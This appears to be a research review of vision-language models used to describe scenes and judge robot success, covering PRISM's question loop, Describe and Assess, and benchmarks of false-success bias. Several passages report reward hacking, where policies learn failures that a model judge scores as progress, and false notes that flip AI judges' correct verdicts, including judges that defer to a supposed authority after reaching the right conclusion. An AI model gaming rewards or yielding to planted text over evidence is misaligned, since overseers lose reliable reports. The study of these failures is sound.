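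In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that training can teach a robot to recognise wording without teaching it to check the scene. They fine-tuned the robot model GR00T N1.7 on kitchen tasks and then gave it instructions that named absent objects. In 200 episodes it never held still, and in 63.5% of them it completed some other task that was possible in the kitchen.

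They then trained three versions of the model to hold still when the instruction was empty, random letters or a neutral sentence. Given such inputs, the new versions stopped completing tasks and rarely touched anything. When an instruction named an absent object, they still started moving every time and completed an unrequested task in 66% to 70% of episodes. The training had included no such instructions, and holding still did not carry over to normal-sounding requests for absent objects.

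## Does knowing the instruction bias a model's account of what a robot did?

Developers increasingly use VLMs to judge whether a robot has completed the task it was given. The VLM receives the instruction and a video of the attempt, and it often reports success when the robot failed. Knowing the instruction may be one cause, just as knowing the goal may have affected the goal-conditioned descriptions in *PRISM*, but the experiments so far do not isolate this effect. In the most relevant experiment, hiding the instruction completely made the judgements worse. They improved only when the model that described the video received a list of objects written by a model that knew the instruction.

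### Why a false report of success matters

Robots can learn by reinforcement learning, in which training makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, explain that to decide which attempts earn a reward, developers usually rely on people who label them by hand or on scoring programs that engineers tune by trial and error. A VLM could replace both, and could also filter training data, compare policies or trigger another attempt.

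Mistaking a failure for a success does more harm when the judgment is used as a reward, because it can teach the robot to fail. If the judgment only decides whether the robot tries again, the mistake spoils one attempt. Suppose a robot succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, and a judge accepts 9 of the 10 successes and 18 of the 90 failures. Two thirds of the rewards then go to failures.

Training also favours the failures that the judge is most likely to accept. In *CriticHack* (2026), researchers trained a policy to open a drawer, using rewards from Robometer, a model that scores robot videos. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. When the reward came from the simulator's record of completion, only the success rate rose. Most failures made little progress and scored low, but opening the wrong drawer looked like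 progress and scored much higher. Training can therefore make this kind of failure more common even if the judge scores real successes even higher.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports a worse case, in which a policy learning to assemble a nut earned more and more reward from a VLM without ever completing the task. According to *SOLE-R1* (2026), general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini fail as sources of reward mainly in this way.

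Robots trained with more accurate judges perform better. Lee and colleagues trained policies in simulation with judges of varying accuracy, and accuracy correlated with the policies' final performance at 0.83. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of programs that control robots, summarises their results from training a real robot arm. The arm's success at picking up and placing objects rose from 5% to 50% with a judge trained for the purpose, but only to 10% with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as the judge. Human rewards raised it to 75%.

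The review also describes an agent that had to build its own success detector and calibrated it on sixteen episodes. The detector then reported 699 successes, 91% of which were actually failures.

### Do judges lean towards success?

Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), in *FailBench*, collected 2,197 recorded attempts by robot arms from 14 public sources, 12 real and two simulated. The robot failed in 1,176 of them, and three quarters of the failures happened naturally rather than by design. Each of 13 VLM-based detectors received the recording and the instruction and judged whether the attempt had succeeded. The score was balanced accuracy, which gives successes and failures equal weight:

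$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{successes recognised}}{\text{all successes}} + \frac{\text{failures recognised}}{\text{all failures}}\right)$$

On one set of 60 attempts, a detector called RoboFAC-7B recognised all 30 failures but only 2 of the 30 successes. Its balanced accuracy was 0.53, and guessing would score 0.5. On its developers' own test, where 80% of the attempts are failures, the same recognition rates would give a plain accuracy of 81%.

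The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, so it misjudged nearly one attempt in four. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.75. Five detectors trained to find robot failures all scored below the general models they were based on, though two were only slightly below. No detector scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success depends on contact between small parts.

Balanced accuracy does not show whether errors are false successes or false failures. The evidence that Gemma leans towards reporting success comes mainly from the researchers' reading of its written reasoning. In one recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl and the bowl stays empty, but the model reports that the apple is clearly visible inside it. In another, grapes appear to be in the gripper from one camera, but two other cameras show them on the table, and the model answers that the robot succeeded. Its reasoning about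 a failed stacking attempt ends with "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No."

These examples are consistent with a tendency to assume success unless something disproves it. But Navasardyan and colleagues read only a small share of the errors, followed no fixed procedure, and state that this part of their analysis has no statistical support. Two of the specialised detectors, including RoboFAC-7B, lean heavily the opposite way, towards reporting failure.

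A few counts from other work support the idea that models lean toward reporting success. According to the review by Li and colleagues, the judge in a system called Thea was wrong in about 7% of 90 checks, each time by counting a failure as a success. A judge in another system, RoboTwin 2.0, accepted 61 of 101 failed runs.

Gemma's wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones, averaging 1,868 characters against 1,464. Navasardyan and colleagues conclude from this that more reasoning does not reduce the bias. But they did not vary the amount of reasoning on the same videos, and hard videos may lead to both longer reasoning and more errors. The comparison therefore shows only that a lack of reasoning doesn't explain the errors.

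Cropping the video helped a little. A model received four frames and the instruction, then drew a rectangle around the region needed to judge the outcome. The detector judged only that region. Gemini 3 Flash's balanced accuracy rose by 2.3 points, as cropping corrected 223 judgements and made 160 correct ones wrong. The gain reached 10.7 points on one set of simulated videos, but accuracy fell on several other sets. The instruction was useful here for choosing where to look, whatever its effect on the verdict.

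### Can text change the verdict on the same video?

Every detector in *FailBench* received the instruction, so the benchmark cannot show whether the instruction caused the bias toward reporting success. Unclear camera views or a general expectation of success could cause the same errors. Other experiments keep the video the same and change the text.

Rewording an instruction can reverse a model's verdict. In one study in Li and colleagues' review, GPT-5.1 scored robot videos against several paraphrases of the same instruction. When the paraphrases changed the vocabulary, it rated the attempt a failure under one paraphrase and a success under another for 15% of the videos. In a second study from the review, researchers paired clips of a robot losing progress with one line of text claiming that it was making progress. The share of correct verdicts that became wrong was 10 to 35 percentage points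 higher with the false claim than with a neutral line. A one-line warning that the text might be wrong removed most of the effect.

Text about an unrelated task can also change a verdict, sometimes from success to failure. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-SystemOneBias*, tested general VLMs and "decision models", which choose from a fixed set of answers without writing out any reasoning. One picture shows a closed drawer, and the question is whether the robot has completed its task of closing it. Clef, a decision model, correctly answered "yes", with a probability of 84%. The researchers then added a note about a different task, moving a bag of chips from the middle drawer to the counter. Clef's answer changed to "no", and the probability of "yes" fell to 18%. Another model, d3, still answered correctly.

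The model may have confused the two tasks, since "no" would be a sensible answer if the robot's job was to put chips on the counter. This is a single example, but irrelevant notes changed 9% of the decision models' answers and 15% of the general models' answers across the whole benchmark. So extra text can distort a model's judgement without biasing it towards reporting success.

False descriptions had a larger effect. When a note contradicted the picture, the decision models changed 23% of their correct judgements of robot success to match the note. In a smaller test covering six kinds of task, the models rejected 86% of the false statements when asked separately whether they were true of the pictures. Yet 26% of the models' answers to the original tasks were wrong when the statements were included. An instruction to rely on the images reduced the error rate to 20%.

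*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found something similar in judges that could use tools to check the work of software agents. One false note from a supposed authority overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In most cases where the two Claude judges changed a correct verdict to a wrong one, the model checked the evidence, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note.

An instruction, like a goal, is not a claim about what the video shows. The experiments therefore show that text can override a video, but not that knowing the task alone has this effect.

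### Folding a shirt, or unfolding it?

In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt, told it that the video showed a robot "unfolding the shirt", and asked for a reward at each moment. The model wrote a short program that measured how much the pixels changed between frames and scaled the results from 0 to 1. The program rewards any movement, so a robot that waved its arm over the shirt could score as well as one that unfolded it.

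Memmel and colleagues call this confirmation bias and attribute it to training on human feedback, which makes models reluctant to challenge a user. The program never identifies anything in the frames, so the example doesn't show that the model perceived unfolding. Besides stating a goal, the prompt also falsely stated that the robot was unfolding the shirt.

Their method, Describe and Assess, separates the account of the video from the judgement. With $o$ for the video and $l$ for the instruction, the basic form is

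$$R(o, l) = A(l, D(o))$$

The describer $D$ is a VLM that receives the video, usually as a few frames, but not the instruction. It writes one description per frame. It is prompted to be objective and not to judge what the robot is trying to accomplish. In a separate call, the assessor $A$ receives the instruction and the descriptions but not the video. It first writes a success criterion, a description of what the scene would look like if the robot had finished. It then scores each description as a percentage of progress towards that state, and the score can rise or fall between frames.

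In one example, the instruction is to turn on a light bulb. The criterion requires the bulb to be lit, with the cord plugged in and the switch on. According to the descriptions, the gripper touches the switch, the bulb remains unlit, and both arms later withdraw. The assessor gives at most 30% progress while the gripper is at the switch, and 0% at the end.

### What the list of objects gives away

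A describer that doesn't know the task can leave out details the assessor needs. If the instruction is to pull out the book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the describer may mention only a book with an orange spine, and the assessor can't tell whether it is the right one. Scene descriptions written without knowing the goal have the same weakness.

Memmel and colleagues therefore added another step. A model that receives both the video and the instruction lists the objects in the scene, relevant and irrelevant ones together. The describer receives this list but still not the instruction. With $E$ for the step that makes the list, the full method is

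$$R(o, l) = A(l, D(o, E(o, l)))$$

The instruction now affects the description through the list. Memmel and colleagues consider the describer "effectively blind" because the list doesn't mark which objects matter. But they also want the list to name objects as precisely as the instruction does. If the list gives one book's full title but only the colours of the others, a describer could guess which book the robot should take. Irrelevant objects hide the goal only if the list names them in as much detail as the relevant ones.

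Removing the instruction does not remove every expectation about what the robot is doing, because the video can also reveal the goal. In the light-bulb example, the describer writes that the gripper is "attempting to manipulate" the switch, although it was prompted not to guess at the robot's purpose.

Listing an absent object would be a more serious problem. Suppose the instruction names a red book, but there is none on the shelf. The model that makes the list has read the instruction, so it may include the book anyway. The describer's prompt then asks for the state of every listed object at each moment, which presupposes that the book is there. Questions with similar presuppositions misled many of the models in HalluScope. The assessor can't correct the error because it never receives the video. It is required to give a score of zero if all the objects needed for the task are absent, but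 this rule fails if the description includes an invented book.

Memmel and colleagues do not report how often the lists contained absent objects. They did pair videos with instructions for other tasks, and their method consistently scored these pairs as showing no progress. If the lists had often led the describer to invent the missing objects, some of these pairs should have scored higher. But many of the mismatches are easy to reject, such as an instruction involving a computer keyboard paired with a video of a robot sorting candy. A harder test would be an instruction involving a red book paired with a video of a shelf that holds only other books.

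The method also did well when the robot handled the wrong object. A robot had to put fruit in a bowl but kept grasping an ice cream cone, and the judge gave those attempts no reward. After about 90 minutes of training with these rewards, the robot's success rate had risen from 10% to 100%. With TOPReward, which asks a VLM whether the video matches the instruction and uses the probability of "True" as the reward, the success rate ended at 5%. But TOPReward ran on a different, smaller model, so hiding the instruction is only one possible reason for the difference.

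### Was hiding the instruction what helped?

To find out which parts of the method matter, Memmel and colleagues removed them one at a time, using Gemini 3.7 Flash. They scored each version by how well it ranked good, mediocre and failed attempts. The measure is a form of Kendall's τ, which in its simplest version is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

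A judge that ranks every pair correctly scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.

| How the judge works | Without a written criterion | With a written criterion |
|---|---|---|
| One call receives the video and the instruction | 0.486 | 0.561 |
| Describer without the instruction or the list, then assessor | 0.343 | 0.457 |
| Describer with the list, then assessor | 0.546 | 0.626 |

Complete blindness lowered the score from 0.561 to 0.457 with a written criterion, and by more without one. Adding the list more than made up for this loss. The full method scored 0.14 above direct prompting, where a single call judges the video without a written criterion. In the simple version of τ, that gain would raise the share of pairs in the right order from 74% to 81%.

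About half of that gain came from the criterion, which a judge can write without hiding anything. The rest, about 0.065, came from replacing the single call with the list, the describer and the assessor. (The text of the paper gives larger gains, 0.18 for the criterion and 0.26 for the full method. Those figures would fit a starting score of about 0.37 rather than 0.486.)

Memmel and colleagues write that a describer that knows the instruction tends to narrate the video as if the robot were completing the task, but they did not test such a describer. A test would keep the same list, describer and assessor, and change only whether the describer receives the instruction. Without that test, the remaining gain could come from hiding the instruction from the describer, from having to describe the video before scoring it, or from the list's reminder to follow particular objects. Showing the describer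 the instruction might lower the score, as Memmel and colleagues expect, or raise it by supplying details that the list leaves out.

Some false successes would probably remain in any case. Models that judge software agents also tend to accept failures, and *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) proposes its own two-step method for these judges. Its judge still accepted some failures, mainly because the underlying model misread the images or reasoned badly about them.

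### Does the gain hold across models?

Memmel and colleagues ran Describe and Assess on 28 models from four families. Its scores generally rose with the price of the model, which they used as a rough measure of capability. They compared it with direct prompting for only some of these models, so the size of the gain across all 28 is unknown. For four Gemini models, they give these values of τ:

| Model | Direct prompting, medium reasoning | Describe and Assess, medium reasoning | Describe and Assess, low reasoning |
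|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.280 | 0.379 | 0.418 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.278 | 0.407 | 0.478 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.499 | 0.517 | 0.609 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.515 | 0.620 | 0.591 |

At medium reasoning, the gain over direct prompting ranged from 0.02 to 0.13. Three of the four models scored even higher with less reasoning, so longer reasoning does not explain the improvement. But changing the reasoning setting alone moved Gemini 3.5 Flash's score by 0.09, far more than its gain over direct prompting at medium reasoning. Memmel and colleagues do not report direct prompting at low reasoning, where it might also have scored higher.

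The gains were smaller for GPT-6 Astra than for weaker models such as Gemini 3 Flash. For Gemini 4 Argon, direct prompting did as well as the full method on the same set of videos. Memmel and colleagues suspect that Google trained the model on those videos, because the method still helped on a small new set they recorded themselves (54 videos of 14 tasks).

On the benchmark from *RoboReward*, where judges score attempts from 1 to 5, Describe and Assess with GPT-6 Astra had an average error of 0.63 points. The older GPT-5.5 had the same error with direct prompting at its highest reasoning setting. In another direct-prompting result, its error was 0.66, so more reasoning may have helped GPT-5.5 slightly.

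## How does a question-answer loop work, and how much does it help?

In *PRISM*, adding a question-answer loop to goal-free descriptions raised an agent's success rate in simulated homes from 69% to 75%. That is only eight or nine more tasks out of 134, though a second policy showed a similar gain. The loop starts from a description written without the goal, so it can avoid errors that the goal might cause in the description, but nobody tested whether it can correct such errors.

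### Earlier loops

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT Asks, BLIP-2 Answers*, used a loop called ChatCaptioner to make captions more detailed. ChatGPT, which wasn't given the image, questioned a VLM called BLIP-2. The loop always began with a request to describe the image in detail. ChatGPT then wrote nine more questions, one at a time, after reading the earlier answers. There was no task, so the questions could be about anything in the picture. On 200 photographs with 1,154 labelled objects, the final captions mentioned 586, while BLIP-2's own captions mentioned 383. The count covers only real objects, so it doesn't show how many the captions invented.

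Human evaluators judged 67% of BLIP-2's answers and 81% of the final captions correct. If errors were independent, all nine answers would be correct for only about 3% of images. The captions must therefore have omitted many of the wrong answers, or the evaluators must have considered them too minor to matter. The evaluators traced 94% of the incorrect captions to a wrong answer.

The researchers also instructed BLIP-2 to answer "don't know" when it was uncertain. It did so for 147 of 1,800 questions. People couldn't answer 88 of these from the image either, and BLIP-2 would have got another 30 wrong, so the instruction prevented 118 bad answers but also 29 correct ones.

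DiscussNav, an agent that follows written directions through buildings, brought such questions into navigation. *Discuss Before Moving* (Long, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes how GPT-4 fills in question templates and a VLM called InstructBLIP answers them. A separate program lists the objects in each view. To reduce hallucination, the templates avoid naming the landmark. If the directions mention a kitchen, the agent asks what room is visible rather than whether there is a kitchen.

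DiscussNav reached its destination 43% of the time with its two vision models and 32% without them. This comparison is unreliable because the test without the models used a small sample of routes, while the full agent's figures are identical to those from the main test of 783 routes.

Skreta, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *REPLAN*, used questions to find out why a robot arm was stuck. For example, the arm might fail to open a microwave because a kettle is in the way. GPT-4 plans the task, and a VLM answers questions about which objects are present and what is blocking a failed action. Another step replaces any object name that isn't on a list of what the scene contains. The robot completed 86% of 80 simulated runs with the VLM and 37.5% without it. This shows the value of having visual information, but not the value of asking questions, because no version had the VLM simply describe the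 scene.

Some of the robot's failures came from the exchange between GPT-4 and the VLM. In one, the robot had to find the cube that matched a crate, but GPT-4's question, "Which cube has the same colour?", didn't mention the crate, and the robot moved the wrong cube. In another, three of the VLM's five answers identified the kettle as the problem and one identified a cabinet door, but the summary named the door, and the robot never moved the kettle.

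These loops use questions to find missing information, whereas *Woodpecker* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) uses them to check a finished text. GPT-3.5 picks out the objects mentioned in the text and writes questions about each one. An object detector determines whether each object is in the image and how many there are, while BLIP-2 answers questions about details such as colour. GPT-3.5 then rewrites the text.

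### PRISM's loop, step by step

Aissi and colleagues designed their loop to fill gaps in a description. Let $V$ be the VLM, $L$ the language model, $o$ the current camera image, $g$ the goal and $p$ the instruction "Describe the scene in detail". The loop has four steps:

$$
\begin{aligned}
d_0 &= V(p, o) \\
(q_1, \dots, q_n) &= L(d_0, g) \\
a_j &= V(q_j, o) \quad \text{for each question } q_j \\
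d &= L(d_0, q_1, a_1, \dots, q_n, a_n)
\end{aligned}
$$

The VLM writes a goal-free description $d_0$. The language model compares it with the goal and writes questions. The VLM answers each question from the image, and the language model merges everything into a final description $d$. The policy then chooses an action from $d$, the goal and the recent history.

The goal $g$ appears only in the second line, so neither the VLM nor the merging step receives it. The goal can affect the final description only through the questions.

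The question prompt tells the language model that it is a robot, gives it the description and the goal, and instructs it to ask about missing information and missing objects. The model must not ask about anything already in the description or about other parts of the house. If nothing is missing, it should reply that it has all the information. Every question must begin with "Do you see", which makes the questions resemble those in POPE.

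In PRISM, the VLM has to explain its answers instead of replying only yes or no. It answers each question without seeing the description, the other questions or its earlier answers, so a mistake in one answer can't influence the next. In ChatCaptioner, by contrast, BLIP-2's prompt included the whole conversation. But PRISM's prompt doesn't give the VLM the option of admitting uncertainty, and the language model asks all its questions at once, so it can't follow up on a doubtful answer.

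The language model's final instruction is to "Remove contradictions and keep only information confirmed by the answers." Following this literally would delete everything in the first description that no question mentioned. In the printed examples, the language model usually keeps such details, so the final text mixes confirmed objects with unchecked ones.

A single language model, Qwen3 4B or Mistral-7B depending on the experiment, writes the questions, merges the answers and serves as the policy. It uses a small set of additional trained weights only when choosing an action.

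### Four questions about an egg

In the egg task, the language model compares the VLM's first description, of a table with plants, bottles, bowls and "other things", with what the task needs:

| What the task involves | What the description mentions | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Something to heat | No egg, only "other things" | Do you see an egg? |
| A way to heat it | Nothing | Do you see a stove or heating source? |
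| Somewhere to put the cooked egg | Bowls | Do you see a plate or container to place the cooked egg on? |
| The destination | A table of unknown type | Do you see a dining table? |

The goal names only the egg and the dining table. The language model adds the stove and the plate from general knowledge, though the agent doesn't need a plate. The predefined questions for the same scene cover the egg, the dining table and a microwave, including whether the microwave is empty, because whoever wrote them knew that these simulated kitchens use a microwave for heating.

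Aissi and colleagues don't print the answers for this example, but suppose the VLM's answers include an egg beside a bowl and no visible stove or other heating source. The merged description would add the egg to the table and the lack of a heating source in view. The policy could then pick up the egg and look for something to heat it with. It might have left the table and searched for an egg elsewhere if it had only the first description.

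The statement about the missing stove is useful too. ChatCaptioner's final prompt to ChatGPT included an instruction to ignore questions answered with "no", which makes sense for a caption, but an object's absence is informative to an agent in the middle of a search.

The merge can also go wrong, as in the CD example. The final description drops the cups, candle and frames from the VLM's first description and adds a chair, a lamp and a clock. The added objects aren't in the first description or the printed answers, and the language model had no image at this step, so it guessed them unless the paper leaves out part of the exchange. It also wrote that there were no CDs "anywhere in the room", which a single camera image can't establish, and a policy that took this literally would stop searching the drawers.

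### How much did the agents gain?

Aissi and colleagues tested the loop on the 134 ALFWorld tasks and on Room-to-Room, where an agent follows written directions through scans of real buildings. An agent succeeds in Room-to-Room if it stops within three metres of its destination. The standard errors below treat the two sets of episodes as independent samples.

| Comparison | Success rates | Difference | Standard error |
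|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, loop against goal-free (Qwen3) | 75% and 69% | 6 points | 5.5 points |
| ALFWorld, loop against goal-free (Mistral) | 77% and 70% | 7 points | 5.4 points |
| ALFWorld, loop against goal-conditioned (Qwen3) | 75% and 64% | 11 points | 5.6 points |
| Room-to-Room, merged answers against appended answers | 46.1% and 35.5% | 10.6 points | 1.4 points |

By this measure, the loop's lead over goal-free descriptions is about one standard error, and its lead over goal-conditioned ones is about two.

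A paired comparison would be more favourable. With Qwen3, the loop gained one task in Pick, three in Clean, two in Heat, one in Cool and one or two in Pick2, and lost ground in no task type. If it won nine tasks and lost none, the probability of a split that lopsided by chance would be

$$\frac{2}{2^9} \approx 0.004$$

But the loop may also have failed some tasks that the other agent completed, which the totals wouldn't show. If the loop won 14 tasks and lost five, the probability would be 0.06. Aissi and colleagues don't report which tasks each agent completed, so the probability could be above or below the usual 5% threshold.

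The result with Mistral makes a real gain more likely, because the loop again gained eight or nine tasks and did no worse in any task type. However, the tasks and the VLM were the same, so this is not a fully independent test. The baseline is also uncertain by a few points. Aissi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) had already built an agent, VIPER, that works from goal-free descriptions. The later paper lists VIPER at 72%, two points above its own goal-free agent with Mistral. Reinforcement learning raised VIPER to 75% and the loop with Mistral from 77% to 80%, so the loop's lead over VIPER stayed at five points.

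Splitting the work between two models didn't help by itself. A single VLM trained to choose actions from the image and a prompt containing the goal succeeded in 69% of tasks with Idefics2 and 68% with Qwen3-VL 4B, about as well as the goal-free agents. But it didn't have to write a description for another model, so the result provides little evidence about goal-conditioned descriptions.

The descriptions also came closer to the simulator's text. With Idefics2, the loop's descriptions scored higher than goal-free ones by 0.082 on ROUGE-L, 0.052 on METEOR and 0.068 on BERTScore. GPT-5 chose the loop's description as the closest of the three in 46.6% of cases. With InternVL, GPT-5 chose it in 66.9% of cases, and the loop again had the best scores on the other three measures.

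These measures can reward guesses about objects outside the picture. They may also favour the loop because its questions carry the simulator's own names for things, such as "cellphone" and "dining table", from the goals into the final text. A goal-free description that mentions a "phone" on a "desk" would match fewer words even if it were equally accurate.

### Asking or merging?

In the Room-to-Room comparison, both agents asked the same kind of questions. One merged the answers into the description, as in PRISM, and the other appended the questions and answers to it. The difference is too large to be chance, but it measures the benefit of merging the answers rather than of asking questions.

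The version that appended answers was a rebuilt DiscussNav that used PRISM's models and questions instead of GPT-4 and the original templates. Its success rate was 7.5 points lower than the original's, and PRISM beat the original by only 3 points. The closest system to a goal-free baseline is a rebuilt LangNav, an agent that navigates from fixed descriptions, which succeeded 32.1% of the time. In these figures, asking questions and appending the answers added about 3 points, and merging the answers instead added almost 11 more.

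Appending the answers makes the policy's prompt much longer than merging them does. In one printed example, the prompt has 1,764 tokens with appended answers and 967 with merged ones. The raw answers also contain contradictions that the policy has to resolve. For the view to the agent's left, one VLM answer is that no stairs are visible, and the next, to a question about a handrail, is that there are "no handrails on the stairs". The merged version reports neither stairs nor a handrail.

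PRISM's policy may also have been better prepared for merged descriptions, because Aissi and colleagues trained it on descriptions from the full loop. They don't say whether they retrained it for each alternative in ALFWorld.

In ALFWorld, the gaps between versions of the loop are much smaller. All of these results are with Qwen3:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Goal-free description, no questions | 69% |
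| Answers only, without the first description | 70% |
| At most one question | 70% |
| Questions and answers appended to the description | 72% |
| At most three questions | 74% |
| Full loop, free number of questions, merged | 75% |
| Predefined questions, answered by the VLM | 77% |
| Predefined questions, answered from the simulator's record | 77% |

The order is plausible, but the standard error is more than five points, so neighbouring rows can't be distinguished. The results with a limit of three questions and with no limit differ by only one task, in Clean. The predefined questions beat the generated ones by two tasks, one in Heat and one in Cool. With no limit, the language model generated two or three questions per step on average, so a limit of three would rarely have changed much.

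Aissi and colleagues attribute the advantage of predefined questions to knowledge of the environment, as with the microwave. That fits the two task types where the difference occurred, but two task types are weak evidence for any explanation.

No version separates the benefit of asking goal-related questions from the benefit of looking at the image more often. The loop calls the VLM several times per step, while the goal-free agent calls it once, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation, whatever the questions are about. The same number of calls with questions about plants and curtains might also have turned up some of the "other things" on the table, as might two more general descriptions merged with the first.

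### How accurate were the answers?

The VLM's answers agreed fairly well with the simulator. Over 1,000 steps, Idefics2's answers had an average precision of 0.91, a recall of 0.93 and an F1 score of 0.92. They were most accurate in Heat (F1 0.98) and least accurate in Cool (0.85) and Pick (0.87).

Aissi and colleagues describe this F1 score as an error rate of 8%, but F1 doesn't measure accuracy, because it ignores correct "no" answers. A precision of 0.91 means that about 9 in 100 "yes" answers were wrong. In Cool, 17 in 100 were wrong. The share of absent objects that the VLM wrongly reported depends on how often the objects it was asked about were in view. If they were in view for half of 1,000 questions, a VLM with the average precision and recall would wrongly report about 46 of the 500 absent objects, or 9%. If they were in view for only a fifth, it would wrongly report about 18 of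 800, or 2%.

The true answers come from the simulator's record, which may include objects outside the picture. If the model answers "no" because such an object isn't visible, its answer could be marked wrong, while a lucky guess could be marked correct.

Replacing the VLM's answers to the predefined questions with perfect ones left the success rate unchanged in all six task types. Aissi and colleagues take this to mean that the answers were already good enough, and that the merge filters out inconsistent ones. That may be true, but the exact match is surprising. An episode lasts about 17 steps with several questions at each, so at an error rate near 8%, most episodes would contain a few wrong answers. Correcting them would probably change the outcome of at least a task or two. The errors may have been harmless because an agent can look again on its next step. The test used predefined questions,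 so it doesn't show what effect perfect answers would have when the language model writes its own questions.

Aissi and colleagues didn't measure how accurate the answers were in Room-to-Room, but two printed examples contradict each other. They appear to show the same view, since their first descriptions are almost identical and mention the same pillar, floor mat and chandelier. In both, the question is "Do you see any staircase leading downwards from where I am currently located?" The VLM answers no in one example, and in the other it answers yes and describes handrails and a landing. Each final description repeats the answer, so whether an agent told to walk down the stairs would find them depends on which answer it got.

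### What the loop costs

Each step took 6.35 seconds with the loop and 2.14 seconds with goal-free descriptions, on the same type of processor. The extra time went on writing the questions, answering them and merging the answers. The agent needed 18% fewer steps per episode with the loop, 17.1 instead of 20.9, but multiplying the averages shows that each episode still took about 2.4 times as long, at 109 seconds instead of 45. The saving in steps therefore offsets only part of the extra time, although Aissi and colleagues argue that it makes up for the slower steps. Some of that saving may also come from the higher success rate, since an agent that fails usually keeps going until it runs out of steps.

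Whether the six-point gain justifies tripling the computation per step depends on the alternatives. A larger VLM might have detected the egg in the first place and done better in the same time, but the experiments don't include one. All the models in PRISM's loop are small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

Stronger models may not need a fixed loop. In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let fourteen frontier models choose every action themselves from camera images, including when to check or correct something. On samples of 100 episodes from six benchmarks for navigation and question answering, the best of these agents exceeded published scores and came close to a human tester or did better. Two hand-designed workflows had much lower success rates on one of the navigation benchmarks, even with the same strong models. Neither workflow was PRISM's, but the result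 suggests that a prescribed sequence of steps can make a capable model perform worse. *VLA-Thinker* (2026), a robot model, also works without a second model to question. It alternates between reasoning and calling visual tools that return new evidence from the image.

### Avoiding an error and correcting one

Aissi and colleagues write that the loop mitigates the errors of goal-conditioned descriptions, and they use the CD as an example. In that example, however, the loop started from a separate, goal-free description that had never mentioned a CD, so there was no false CD to remove. To test whether the loop corrects such errors, the researchers would have had to start it from the description that included the CD.

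The loop would probably have failed that test, because its prompt tells the language model not to ask about anything already in the description. If the description includes a CD that isn't on the table, the language model is told not to ask about it, and the false CD would pass into the final description unless the answer to another question happened to contradict it. The design is suited to filling in omissions, such as the black pen that the VLM reported only when asked, but it relies on the first description containing no false objects.

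Woodpecker suits the opposite problem, because it asks about objects a text already mentions. Yin and colleagues tested it on POPE questions by treating each VLM's answer as a claim to check. With randomly chosen absent objects, accuracy rose from 54.7% to 85.3% for MiniGPT-4 and from 62.0% to 86.3% for mPLUG-Owl. With adversarially chosen ones, mPLUG-Owl's accuracy rose from 56.3% to 81.0%. On another benchmark, the researchers replaced the VLM with a program that always answered "yes", and 79.2% of its answers were right after correction.

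So questions can correct errors already in the text, but the improvement came largely from the object detector. The four VLMs' accuracy on the random questions ranged from 54.7% to 86.0% before correction and from 85.3% to 87.7% afterwards, so the final accuracy hardly depended on which VLM had given the first answer. LLaVA, the strongest of the four, gained less than two points, and its recall fell from 84.0% to 78.7% because Yin and colleagues' method also rejected some objects that were in the images.

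There is little evidence that correction improves descriptions, as opposed to yes-or-no answers. Yin and colleagues had GPT-4V rate descriptions written in response to ten requests. Correction raised the accuracy ratings for all four VLMs, from 7.0 to 8.2 out of 10 for MiniGPT-4 but only from 5.4 to 5.7 for mPLUG-Owl. The corrected descriptions also included each object's coordinates, which may have made them look more reliable to GPT-4V.

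A loop may not need a separate detector to find such errors. *CLOSE* (2026) reports that VLMs write many hallucinated objects into their captions, but that asking the same model about each object separately detects them well. So PRISM's VLM might have rejected the CD in its own goal-conditioned description if the language model had asked about it.

The rule for using the answers also matters. PRISM's prompt calls for keeping only what the answers confirm, so a wrong "no" can delete a real egg. *Taming Object Hallucinations with Verified Atomic Confidence Estimation* (2025) rewords each checking question nine times. Its prompt, by contrast, tells a language model to keep the original answer unless the evidence against it is highly specific and directly relevant. This protects a correct answer from one bad reply, but also leaves an invented object in place when the evidence against it is vague.

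## When does asking questions correct an error, and when does it repeat it?

A question about an invented object helps only if the VLM's answer contradicts its description. *CLOSE* measured how often this happens with two VLMs. Each model wrote long captions, then was given the image without the caption and asked "Is there a … in this image?" about each object it had mentioned. The models answered "no" for 44% to 62% of the objects they had invented and "yes" for the rest, so asking exposed roughly half of the false objects. For an agent, a confirmed false object may be worse than an unchecked one, because the agent treats it as a fact in its next step.

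Han, Hao and colleagues (2025) got better results from a smaller check in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*. They turned the contents of captions into 100 short questions per model and judged the answers by hand. When asked whether an object existed, LLaVA-1.5-7B was right in 94% of its "no" answers and 97% of its "yes" answers. Because most objects in a caption are real, a model can accept many of the invented ones and still be right in most of its "yes" answers. In the main test of *CLOSE*, for example, the same model's captions mentioned 1,232 real objects and 431 invented ones. If it answered "yes" for every real object and for 38% to 56% of the invented ones, 84% to 88% of its "yes" answers would be right. The 97% is higher than that, but each percentage comes from few cases because the 100 questions were spread over three topics and two possible answers.

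The other two topics were harder. Answers about attributes such as colour were right about 80% of the time, and answers about how objects relate to each other were right about 75% of the time. A loop that asks whether the egg is behind the bowl should therefore get more wrong answers than one that asks whether there is an egg.

### Neutral questions and follow-ups

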